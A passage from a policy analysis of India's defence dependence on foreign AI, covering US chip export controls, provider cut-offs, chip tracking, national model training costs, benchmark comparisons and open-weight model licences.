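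In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues for government interventions short of a complete shutdown. Restricting only hacking-related requests, for instance, would have left a foreign agency's translation and summarisation tools running in June.

By December 2026 foreign customers could again buy leading American models. Anthropic sells the newer Claude Fable 5.2 directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But the framework was still secret in mid-October and appears to have remained so. The courts have not settled the legal question, and BIS has not given up the power it claimed. Some allied governments are seeking guarantees of access, which would protect them better than the present arrangement if they were binding.

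### When the provider decides

Nayara Energy runs a refinery at Vadinar in Gujarat that has about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49 per cent of Nayara, and on 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned the company. Four days later Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, whose staff lost their Outlook email and Teams accounts. Neither India nor the United States had sanctioned the company. Nayara said that Microsoft had acted without notice and had cut it off from its own data, although it had paid for its licences in full.

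Nayara moved its email to the Indian provider Rediff and announced on 28 July that it had gone to the Delhi High Court. Microsoft had restored the services by the time the case came before the court on 30 July, so the judges did not have to rule on whether the suspension was lawful.

This case involved hosted email, but access to a model through an API can be cut off in the same way. Legal pressure from Brussels led an American company to cut off an Indian customer. A provider that does business in Europe may reasonably decide that losing one customer is cheaper than risking a penalty there, even when the law is unclear. An Indian ministry is a less likely target than a partly Russian-owned refiner, but its contractors may be easier targets, and a shipyard or missile supplier could lose a cloud-based assistant this way.

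An Indian lawsuit put pressure on Microsoft because the company has business in India and was free to restore the service. An Indian judge could not have helped Anthropic's customers in June, because Anthropic would have faced criminal penalties at home for obeying. A customer's own courts can therefore help when a provider chooses to cut off service, but they can do little when the provider's government orders it to.

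Providers sometimes warn customers before cutting off access. In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China and other unsupported places that it would block their API traffic from 9 July, about two weeks later. A provider can also suspend a customer for breaking its terms of use. For armed forces, the usual risk is breaking a vendor's limits on military work.

### If Chinese developers stopped publishing

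A halt to Chinese open-weight releases would take longer to affect a ministry, because the models it has already downloaded would keep running. A copy of Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight and fits on one ordinary hard disk, though the ministry also needs to archive the software that runs it.

If Chinese developers stopped releasing open-weight models, the ministry would not get newer versions. The UK institute estimates that open-weight models already trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills. After a year without Chinese releases, the best open model would be 16 to 19 months behind, unless another developer released comparable models.

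China has commercial and diplomatic reasons to keep releasing open-weight models. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares this approach to Huawei's strategy in telecoms, with companies giving the weights away and selling the products around them. The same strategy means Beijing could later withhold new models. It also has a legal tool, because in August 2020 it added some AI techniques to its list of technologies that need an export licence. Developers may also stop releasing weights for business reasons. Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models but did not release those of Qwen3-Max.

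### Warning and remedy in each case

Most of these remedies take longer than a headquarters can wait during a crisis, so a ministry needs to have a replacement model installed and tested beforehand.

| What happens | Warning | What keeps working | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Washington orders a developer to stop serving foreigners** | Hours at most; Anthropic's customers had none | Models the order does not name, and any model on the ministry's own machines | Switch to another model. Press Washington through diplomats while the developer negotiates, which took 18 days in June. An American lawsuit is unlikely to be faster |
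| **US officials limit who gets a new model** | None before the launch, because the rules are secret | Every model already on sale | Ask to become a trusted partner, without knowing the criteria. Otherwise wait for general release, which took 12 days for GPT-5.6 |
| **The provider suspends a customer** | None for Nayara; about two weeks for OpenAI's users in China | Data and software that the customer also holds elsewhere | Move to another provider. Sue at home if the provider does business there; Nayara had its services back in about eight days |
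| **Chinese developers stop publishing weights** | Possibly none, but the effects take months to matter | Every model the ministry has already downloaded | Keep using and fine-tuning the archived copy. Look for open-weight models from other countries, or pay for a national one |

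## How the supply of foreign chips can be cut off

A ministry with an archived copy of Kimi K3 still needs chips to run it. If the United States stopped exporting chips, the harm would build slowly, as existing machines failed and the armed forces needed more of them. But the United States also claims authority over chips after they are sold, and in December 2026 Congress was close to requiring a way to track exported chips.

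### How US chip controls work

BIS, the agency behind the June order against Anthropic, also decides which chips need an export licence, based on how powerful the chip is, which country it is going to and who will use it.

BIS measures a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The strictest controls start at 4,800, or at 1,600 for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. Without the lower threshold, a manufacturer could split one controlled chip into several uncontrolled ones.

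A drone's chip can fall far below these thresholds. If an image-recognition model needs ten billion operations per picture and the camera takes 30 pictures a second, the chip must do 0.3 trillion operations a second, which at 8 bits each gives a score of 2.4. The controls therefore matter a great deal for language models at a headquarters but very little for target recognition on a drone.

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, while D:1 and D:4 contain others that raise national-security or missile concerns. Group A:5 contains close partners. India has gradually gained more favourable treatment. BIS removed it from D:2, D:3 and D:4 in 2011 and added it to A:5 in 2018, after India joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls.

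Chip exports can require a licence because of the user's nationality, even when the destination alone would not require one. BIS guidance from May 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips going to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. A Chinese company's data centre in Mumbai would therefore need a licence for chips that an Indian company in the same city could import without one.

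BIS reviews some licence applications with a presumption of refusal and others case by case, so a licence requirement isn't always a ban. In January 2026 it moved to case-by-case review for sales to China of chips with a total processing performance under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 falls under both limits, so exporters can apply to sell China, the main target of the controls, the same chip on which an Indian headquarters might run Sarvam 105B.

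US export controls can also apply to chips bought from companies outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over a chip made abroad if its production relied on certain American technology, software or equipment. Practically every advanced chip factory outside China relies on these. A processor designed in Bengaluru and made in Taiwan would come under US law if its performance were above the thresholds. It would not need a licence to enter India today, but BIS could require one.

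### From a national cap to a list of five countries

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration extended chip licensing to the whole world through BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. The rule divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Britain and Japan, could buy chips almost freely. China and other embargoed countries remained shut out. All other countries, including India, Israel and Poland, faced a national cap of 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H200s, which each could double by signing an agreement with Washington.

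India's public pool of 38,000 GPUs would have used about three-quarters of that cap if every chip in it were as powerful as an H200. Private companies would have had to compete for much of the rest. The armed forces could have bought chips more easily, because the rule exempted small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer, according to PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains*. That is about 1,700 H200s, enough to run 850 copies of Sarvam 105B at two chips each. The cap would have hurt India's plans to train large models much more than its ability to run them for the military.

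The cap never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The compliance firm Kharon quotes the bureau as saying that the rule damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

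No replacement followed for eighteen months. In February 2026 the Commerce Department circulated a draft that sorted buyers by order size instead of by country, with easier treatment for shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The draft disappeared from the government's tracking system in March, according to Tom's Hardware, and an official said it had never got past an early stage. Because the existing cap was unenforced and the draft had been abandoned, an Indian official planning a five-year purchase during this period could not have known what limits would apply.

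The replacement came out on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. Foreign diplomats who want to influence the next rule may therefore need good contacts outside the Commerce Department.

The new rule formally repeals most of the diffusion rule, including its category for the weights of closed models, but keeps that rule's worldwide reach over chips made abroad. It also restores licence requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, unless the buyer has an American parent company. Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent to those five countries would end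 up elsewhere, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

The other main change concerns data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia that it could not import, because BIS had not treated remote use as an export. An exporter anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H200s) to companies from D:5 countries or Macau.

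### What the November rule means for India

India does not need a licence for ordinary purchases under this rule. It is not one of the five named countries, and its removal from D:4 and promotion to A:5 indicate that the restored country licences do not apply to it either. Indian buyers face no cap, so they are better off than they would have been under the diffusion rule.

The data-centre control does apply in India. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it continues to apply after the chips are sold. It covers later changes of use, so an Indian cloud company that bought chips for local customers may need a licence before renting many of them to a Chinese one. It also applies to whoever holds the chips, even if they had no part in the original purchase. American chips remain covered after an Indian manufacturer builds them into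 its own servers, because BIS does not apply its usual exemption for small amounts of American content in foreign products.

Operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading customers among several sites, because BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that work as a single system. Operators already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS can thus punish an operator abroad by refusing it the next generation of chips, without taking it to court.

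This could affect even a defence ministry that has no Chinese customers, because its computing capacity would stop growing if its cloud provider also served a large Chinese company and lost access to new chips. Within a week of the rule, chip sellers were warning neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, against such customers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity* (2026). A ministry therefore has good reason to ask its provider who its other customers are.

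The list of five countries should worry India more than the data-centre control. Singapore and Thailand have close ties with Washington, and Brazil is a large democracy outside any arms embargo. BIS added them because of the risk of smuggling, which can develop in a friendly country. India has some exposure to this risk, as Bloomberg reported in 2024 that a Mumbai drug company had exported more than a thousand advanced Dell AI servers to Russia. Stricter Indian checks on resale would probably do more to keep the country off a future list than another declaration of partnership.

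### The defence bill

Congress may soon write some chip controls into law. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, and Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, citing Politico). This was the last approval they needed to join the bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal 2026).

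The measures were not yet law on 5 December. Congress expected the text within days. Both chambers would then have to pass it and the president would have to sign it. Nvidia successfully lobbied to have a similar measure removed from the previous year's bill. But Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so measures that stay in the text are very likely to become law.

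The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It should not affect India directly. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, and would give partner countries 150 days to align their own controls. Its main targets are ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Both countries were in the diffusion rule's top tier and have more to bargain with than India, because they make machines that the American chip industry cannot easily replace, yet neither has been able to keep its companies out of the bill.

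The Chip Security Act would affect Indian buyers most. It would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports it, wants "any chip that leaves the United States" to carry a tag showing its destination country. She is concerned about smuggling, and Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang acknowledged to senators on 3 December that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

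### Control after delivery

A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A server in Mumbai could confirm in this way that a chip was in western India and not in Shenzhen, from which any reply would take over 40 milliseconds. (Such keys can also attest to what a chip ran, which helps with verifying a model's origin.)

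The method reveals only a rough location, and a chip cannot be made to appear closer than it is. A commercial data centre could accept it fairly easily, but an air-gapped military network could not, because the chip has to answer a message from outside. Monitoring inventory through signed declarations or visits by inspectors might be an alternative, but few armed forces would want an American inspector in a classified computer room. The ministry's best chance of an exemption is to negotiate one while the Commerce Department is writing the detailed rules.

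On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits, Faisal reports. The requirement probably covers Indian companies that rent GPUs to the public. It may not cover a military that runs its own machines, though Nvidia could extend it later.

Tracking a chip is different from being able to disable it. China raised the possibility of remote shutdown on 31 July 2025, when its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a slower chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American proposals for tracking chips and said US experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature, but it published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied the allegation, and its chief security officer,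 David Reber, argued that a hidden switch would be a dangerous weakness because hackers could find it too.

Both sides had something to gain, since Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips and Nvidia wanted to keep selling. Still, the evidence favours Nvidia, because Chinese laboratories had thousands of its chips, the skills to take them apart and strong reason to publicise any backdoor they found. However, a well-hidden backdoor does nothing until triggered, so failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

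A buyer can check only part of what it receives. Its engineers can X-ray a circuit board for extra components and compare it with boards bought elsewhere. They can also verify the digital signature on the firmware, the low-level software inside the chip, to confirm that nobody altered it after Nvidia released it. But a valid signature does not show what the firmware does, and Nvidia does not publish all of its source code. Cutting a chip open to inspect it destroys it, and a clean result would apply only to that chip. The H200 also has about 80 billion transistors, so a few malicious circuits would be extremely hard to spot.

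The ministry can test the machines by running them for several weeks without a network connection, with their clocks set years ahead, to see whether any software stops when a licence or certificate expires. It can also record everything they try to send. An air gap blocks remote shutdown commands, but it would not stop a trigger hidden in data the ministry loads. Expired licences and missing updates are much more likely to make a machine fail than a secret switch, and these tests can catch them before a crisis.

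### Four years without new chips

Suppose exports to India stopped tomorrow and 5 per cent of the chips in its public pool failed each year. After four years 38,000 × 0.95⁴, or about 31,000, would remain. If the loss were 10 per cent a year, about 25,000 would. Suppose too that the world's AI computing capacity doubled each year, which is slower than its recent growth:

| Years without resupply | Chips still working | India's share of world capacity (today = 100) | The same share if no chip failed |
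|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 36,100 | 48 | 50 |
| 2 | 34,300 | 23 | 25 |
| 3 | 32,600 | 11 | 13 |
| 4 | 31,000 | 5 | 6 |

The pool would lose less than a fifth of its chips but about 95 per cent of its share of world capacity. Nearly all of the loss in share would come from growth in capacity elsewhere, so preventing every failure would barely reduce that loss.

The effect of an embargo depends on the use. It would hardly affect the summariser if the ministry had some spare chips, but it would make training a national model to keep up with foreign ones hopeless. Network defence falls in between, because the defender could keep up with improving attackers only by using its existing machines more efficiently. India might still narrow the gap through better software, since developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computing.

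The example also overstates how many chips the armed forces could readily use. The 38,000 chips belong mostly to private cloud companies, whose subsidised customers are start-ups and researchers. The ministry would need the legal power to take over some of the chips in an emergency, and most are in buildings it has not cleared for secret data.

### Preparing for a cut-off

Stockpiling spare chips is the simplest remedy, and it is cheap when the chips are for running models. A ministry that loses 5 per cent of its chips each year and wants 1,000 working after four years would need to buy about 1,230 now. At an assumed $30,000 each, the extra 230 cost around $7 million. The ministry also needs spare memory, power supplies, network switches and cooling parts, because a failure in one of these can stop a whole server.

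Storing far more than that would be of little use, because chips become outdated in storage. Suddenly buying many more chips than the armed forces could use might also make American officials suspect resale. India can currently import chips without a cap, so a modest reserve is easy to build now but may not be later.

India's public computing pool already includes chips from more than one American company. This helps if Nvidia runs short or drops a customer, but not against an American embargo, which would also cover AMD and Google. Buying from South Korean companies such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI would spread the political risk somewhat, but their chips depend on factories that use American equipment, so BIS could restrict those too. Chinese chips would avoid American control but make India rely on its main military rival.

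A second supplier is also useful only if the ministry's software runs on its chips. Much AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving it to another maker's chips can take months. The ministry should run its summariser on two makes of chip from the start, even if most of the machines it buys use only one.

Designing its own chips would let India choose what goes into them and keep the plans, but it would not give India a factory. The plant that Tata is building in Gujarat with Taiwan's Powerchip will make chips at 28 nanometres and larger, while the H200 is made in Taiwan on a process several generations more advanced. An Indian rival to the H200 would therefore need a foreign factory, where BIS could apply its export controls.

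The outlook is better for smaller chips. A 28-nanometre processor could handle the 0.3 trillion operations a second that the drone's recogniser needs, and it would fall far below the American thresholds. Drones also use up chips faster than headquarters do, because many drones are lost in combat. If India has money for only one military chip programme, it should start with these smaller chips and keep buying foreign ones for its large models.

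*Shared machines.* In February 2026 G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, and Cerebras, an American chipmaker, announced a supercomputer for India with a capacity of 8 exaflops, or 8 billion billion operations a second. The plan includes C-DAC, India's state computing centre. The machine is to be located in India, follow Indian rules and keep its data in the country. Assuming 16-bit operations, it would match about 8,000 H200 chips, or a fifth of the public pool.

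The arrangement brings in money and gives India a chip design that does not depend on Nvidia. But Cerebras is American, so Washington could still withhold spare parts and engineers and block expansion. India would also have to consider a third government, the UAE's, because G42's standing in Washington affects what G42 can buy. G42 cut its ties to Chinese suppliers under American pressure before Microsoft invested in it in 2024.

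India could reasonably use such a machine to train models on public data and then copy the weights to military computers, so that it would still have the models if the partnership broke down.

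## Building a national model

The computing for a national model like Sarvam 105B costs about $1 million at ordinary rental prices. One attempt at a frontier model costs more than a hundred times as much, and the price rises every year.

### From raw text to a working model

The developer first collects text, and Indian languages have little of it online. The public collection FineWeb holds over 14 trillion English words, while its multilingual counterpart holds about 11 billion Hindi words, according to *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), by Nvidia and AI4Bharat, a laboratory at IIT Madras. The two organisations used AI to translate English documents into 22 Indian languages, producing about 2.8 trillion tokens.

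A model trained on translated text learns mostly what English-language websites contain, and automatic checks miss some translation errors. When the researchers translated test questions with a similar process, native speakers accepted only 73 per cent of a sample that had passed an automatic check. According to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, the company also generated some of its training text artificially and gave a large share of the mixture to the ten most-spoken Indian languages.

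The next step is the main training run, or pre-training. Sarvam 105B is a "mixture of experts", a model in which most of the weights are divided into groups called experts. It uses only a few experts for each token, so about 10 billion of its 105 billion weights are active at a time. This makes it much cheaper to train and run than if it used all of them.

After pre-training, a model can continue a text but follows instructions poorly. Sarvam's engineers fine-tuned theirs on examples of good answers, including some about risks specific to India. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and software rewards the answers that pass a check, such as code that runs correctly. They left out problems that the model always or never solved, because it would have learned little from them. A defence ministry could add its own examples to the fine-tuning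 data, such as patrol reports paired with summaries that officers have approved.

It is hard to test a national model without relying on foreign ones. Sarvam translated 110 English prompts into 22 Indian languages and compared its model's answers with those of rivals. It used two closed American models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to write the reference answers and Google's Gemini 3 to judge the results. A ministry that wants to keep testing if it loses access to such models needs officers and linguists who can mark the answers.

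A model also becomes outdated, because its knowledge ends when the developer stops collecting data and because rival models improve. On 22 November 2026 Sarvam released new weights for the 105B model, nine months after the first version. Its average on eight tests of conversational tasks rose from 42.6 to 73.9, and its Indian-language score from 30.1 to 79.1, according to *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行* (葉, 2026). Sarvam still reports 12 trillion tokens for the main training run, so the gains probably came from further training, which costs far less than training a new model from scratch. A compressed version now fits on one Nvidia card with 96 gigabytes of memory.

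Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B* explains that the company moved its API customers to the new weights under the old model name, so they did not have to change their code. This is convenient for a bank, but a military user would want to test the new weights before anyone relied on them. It therefore has a reason to hold its own copy of the model even when the supplier is Indian.

### What the main run costs

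A simple rule gives the computing that pre-training needs:

operations ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition for each active weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations for each, for a total of about six.

Sarvam 105B has about 10 billion active weights and learned from 12 trillion tokens, so its main run needed about 7 × 10²³ operations. An H200 falls well short of its theoretical 989 trillion operations a second, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If it manages 400 trillion useful ones, the run takes 500,000 GPU-hours, or about $1 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The same assumptions give these figures for other runs:

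| Run | Active weights | Tokens | Operations | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 30B | 2.4 billion | 16 trillion | 2.3 × 10²³ | 160,000 | $0.3 million |
| Sarvam 105B | 10 billion | 12 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 500,000 | $1 million |
| A model with a trillion weights (assumed figures) | 50 billion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 million | $8 million |
| A run of 10²⁶ operations | | | 10²⁶ | 69 million | $139 million |

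The third row is a guess at what Sarvam may need next. In July, the company announced plans to build a model with more than a trillion weights from scratch in India, according to Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*. That would make it about as large as the largest open-weight models, but training it could still take far less computing than training a frontier model. The last row is the level at which the Biden administration's diffusion rule would have begun to control the weights of closed models.

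The supercomputer that G42 and Cerebras plan for India could repeat the main training run of Sarvam 105B in under three days, if it too reached 40 per cent of its theoretical speed. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy the whole machine for about a year.

### What the sums leave out

These figures exclude staff, who cost more than the chips for a model of Sarvam's size. A hundred engineers at an assumed $100,000 each would cost $10 million a year, ten times the cost of the main run. Chips are the largest cost for frontier models, at half to two-thirds of development cost by Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate, with researchers at a quarter to half. A $139 million run therefore suggests a total of roughly $210 million to $280 million.

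The sums also leave out small trial runs to compare designs, failed runs, the computing for reinforcement learning, and the cost of collecting, cleaning and translating the data. If all this took three times as much computing as Sarvam's main run, the bill for chips would still be only about $4 million.

Better methods halve the computing needed to reach a given level of ability roughly every eight months, according to estimates cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. At that rate, after two years a developer could match today's $139 million model for about $17 million. A country willing to wait can therefore afford to match models that were once at the frontier.

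For a country that wants to keep up with the newest models, training costs grow 2.4- to 3.5-fold a year. If the first annual run cost $139 million, the third would cost $800 million to $1.7 billion. The three runs would total at least $1.3 billion, excluding researchers' pay. That is more than the entire budget of the IndiaAI Mission, which also has to cover shared chips, datasets, training courses and start-up finance.

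### India's programme

The Indian government has approved 20 models from 12 firms under the ₹10,372 crore IndiaAI Mission. Business Standard reported in November that some are general language models and others are small models for particular sectors. Sarvam and BharatGen have released several models each. Gnani, Fractal, Tech Mahindra and others expect to release theirs within 12 to 15 months. The government has also asked defence bodies, which are developing their own air-gapped models, to look at how they could use the Mission's models.

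The subsidy per model is small. Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar said start-ups get GPUs at a 40 per cent discount and the government pays the cloud companies, not Sarvam (Kanchwala, *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*). At $2 per GPU-hour, the discount on the main run of the 105B model would be worth about $400,000.

Two of the newer releases, ZenteiQ's Dhīr 2B and 5B, may suit the armed forces better than a larger model would. They can run on a phone without a network and answer questions from documents stored on it, and their intended users include the defence sector, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026). A patrol without a signal could use one to search an equipment manual. The Mission gives many Indian teams experience building models, but spreading the money over 12 firms leaves none of them with enough computing power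 to approach the frontier.

### The 80 per cent claim

A government official told Business Standard that some domestic models had reached up to 80 per cent of the capacity of leading frontier models. The official did not name the models or the test, so the claim is hard to check.

The best independent scores for general ability come from Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026). In April the company gave Sarvam 105B 18 and Sarvam 30B 12 on its Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks. The top model had scored 51 when the company introduced that version of the index, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, so Sarvam 105B reached about 35 per cent of the leader's score. Open-weight models of similar size also scored higher, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with 33.

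Nvidia and AI4Bharat later tested an October version of Sarvam 105B against nine other open-weight models in Indian languages. The table sets some of their results beside the April index score:

| Test | Sarvam 105B | Best rival tested | Sarvam as a share of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge from Indian exams | 84 | 90 (Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super) | 94% |
| Graduate-level science | 72 | 88 (Nemotron 3.5 Super) | 82% |
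| Very hard mathematics, 12 questions | 22 | 58 (Nemotron 3.5 Super) | 39% |
| Translation from English | 82 | 60 (Meta's Muse Glimmer) | 136% |
| General ability, Artificial Analysis | 18 | 51 (OpenAI's GPT-5.2) | 35% |

The official's figure of 80 per cent is almost certainly too high if Sarvam is compared with the leading closed models. An official could get that figure from this table only by choosing an easier test and comparing Sarvam with open-weight models. Easy tests make the gap look smaller because every good model scores close to the maximum. The leading models have also improved a lot since GPT-5.2. Sarvam compares its November model with Google's Flash-Lite, a cheap and lightweight model.

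Neither organisation behind the Indian-language tests is neutral. Nvidia was testing its own models, and Kumar helped found AI4Bharat before Sarvam. Still, *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds that most published results for Indian models come from their developers, who use different tests, so a comparison on one common set is valuable.

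Sarvam's lead in translation matters to an army that works in many languages, but so do its weaknesses. Artificial Analysis found that Sarvam 105B tends to guess when it lacks the answer, which is a problem in an intelligence assistant. It completed 1.5 per cent of difficult command-line tasks, against 20.5 per cent for the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air, so the April version would have been little use for defending a network. On *IndicDBBench* (2026), which tests how well models turn questions into database queries, Sarvam 105B got 20 per cent right in English and 15 per cent in Hindi. A logistics officer could not rely on it to query a stock database in either language. The November version may do better on all of these.

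### South Korea and the United Kingdom

South Korea has run its programme as a contest. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to build models from scratch, with the aim of reaching 95 per cent of the performance of leading global models. In January 2026 it dropped two of them, including Naver Cloud, whose model had raised doubts about its originality. SK Telecom, a remaining team, used roughly 1.8 million to 2.7 million GPU-hours to train A.X K1, judging by the number of chips and days. At $2 per GPU-hour that is $3.6 million to $5.4 million, so the rule's estimates for mid-sized models are at least the right order of magnitude. Unlike India's programme, the contest concentrates chips on fewer teams as it goes on. But losing teams may break up, and the country would then lose some of the skills it paid for.

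The United Kingdom has put less weight on a national language model. In 2025 it set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to back British companies and research, and opened Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Isambard-AI could repeat Sarvam's main training run in about four days, so a lack of computing power does not explain Britain's choice. Britain is strong in testing, and its AI Security Institute helps it decide which foreign model to trust with a task. But this skill could not replace the American models that the institute lost access to in June.

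### Whether to build

Vivek Raghavan, Sarvam's other co-founder, argues that a country without its own AI capability will become a mere consumer of other countries' technology, which he calls "technological colonisation", according to Business Today. He asks people to judge sovereignty over decades, and accepts that India will have to import chips for perhaps another five years. Raghavan has an interest in this argument because his company sells the product, but the costs support his case for mid-sized models. Even with $10 million a year for engineers, a programme of Sarvam's size would cost a tiny fraction of India's defence budget of more than $70 billion. The lasting benefit would be a team that knows how to train the next model, because any single model will be out of date within a year or two.

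Chandrika Kaushik, a director general at DRDO, told the news agency ANI that India "can't afford to depend on" foreign AI models in defence because it must be sure that its systems are trustworthy (interview carried by Asianet Newsable). An Indian developer can tell the defence ministry what went into a model and who handled it, but a foreign developer may refuse to. However, Indian models also learn from the open web, where anybody can plant text, so the ministry must test them too. DRDO has a framework for evaluating whether AI is trustworthy.

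Kaushik's argument is most convincing for a drone's target recogniser, which India can afford to build itself, and least convincing for network defence, where a weak model is inadequate even if it can be trusted. If the government does tell critical departments to avoid foreign frontier models, it should still allow their use for finding flaws in the ministry's software.

The best-known advocate of the opposite view is Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys. He urged India to become the world's "use-case capital" and leave large language models to the global technology companies. He was right about frontier models, since three years of training runs would use up the IndiaAI Mission's budget. His argument is weaker for mid-sized models, since Sarvam has built one with about $1 million of computing. But building a model can occupy engineers for a year when they could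 be writing logistics software, and in a country short of AI specialists that loss matters more than the price of the chips. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting an open-weight model costs single-digit millions of dollars, so adaptation saves scarce expertise more than money. Nilekani's advice also leaves the armed forces exposed if a foreign supplier's government cuts them off during a crisis.

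Joshi of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argues for "managed interdependence", in which a country builds its own capacity in some areas and shares the rest with partners. Her comparison of India with the United Arab Emirates is the best evidence that money alone cannot buy independence. The UAE has reportedly spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024, more than a hundred times the IndiaAI Mission's budget. It has published its own open-weight models, but American pressure to drop Chinese technology has made it more dependent on the United States.

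Her approach fits the costs best, but it does not specify which parts a ministry should build. Woodward and Rogoyski's estimates help with that choice. They put machines to run models for government and critical infrastructure at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and testing and specialist training at tens of millions a year. A country could have both for roughly the price of one frontier-scale model. India can afford to add a permanent team that trains a mid-sized model and renews it every year, and it should, because without one it would take part in the interdependence mostly as a buyer. Portugal or Chile would get more from a shared regional team.

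Sarvam already offers other developers' models alongside its own. Its Token Factory service rents out several open-weight models, some of them foreign, on chips it obtained without government support. Critics accuse the company of straying from its purpose of building Indian models. Kumar replies that Indian companies need fast models that keep their data in the country, and that running other developers' models does not conflict with training its own.

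## Running an openly released foreign model

Sarvam's Token Factory can rent out foreign models because their developers published the weights online. A defence ministry can download the same files itself, copy them to machines with no outside connection and run them there. It still has to comply with the licence and own enough chips, and the developer may never publish another version.

### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

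The software that runs a downloaded model reads the weights from the ministry's own disk and never contacts the developer, so the developer has no account to suspend. Sharma likens China's AI strategy to Huawei's but accepts that the comparison fails here, because a user can copy a weights file and keep it forever.

In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had fine-tuned an old version of Meta's Llama to answer military questions. Meta's terms forbade military use, but the company could do little more than object once it had released the model.

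A government that wants good relations with its suppliers can't treat their licences lightly. Meta bans military use of its Llama models, with exceptions for American agencies and a list of allies, but India was not among the countries it named in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b under the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't ban military use.

Licences can also tighten from one version to the next. Moonshot's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required only the largest commercial users to display the model's name, but its licence for Kimi K3 requires large businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot (Willison, 2026). A ministry running K3 for its own officers is not such a business, but an Indian cloud company hosting it for the ministry might be.

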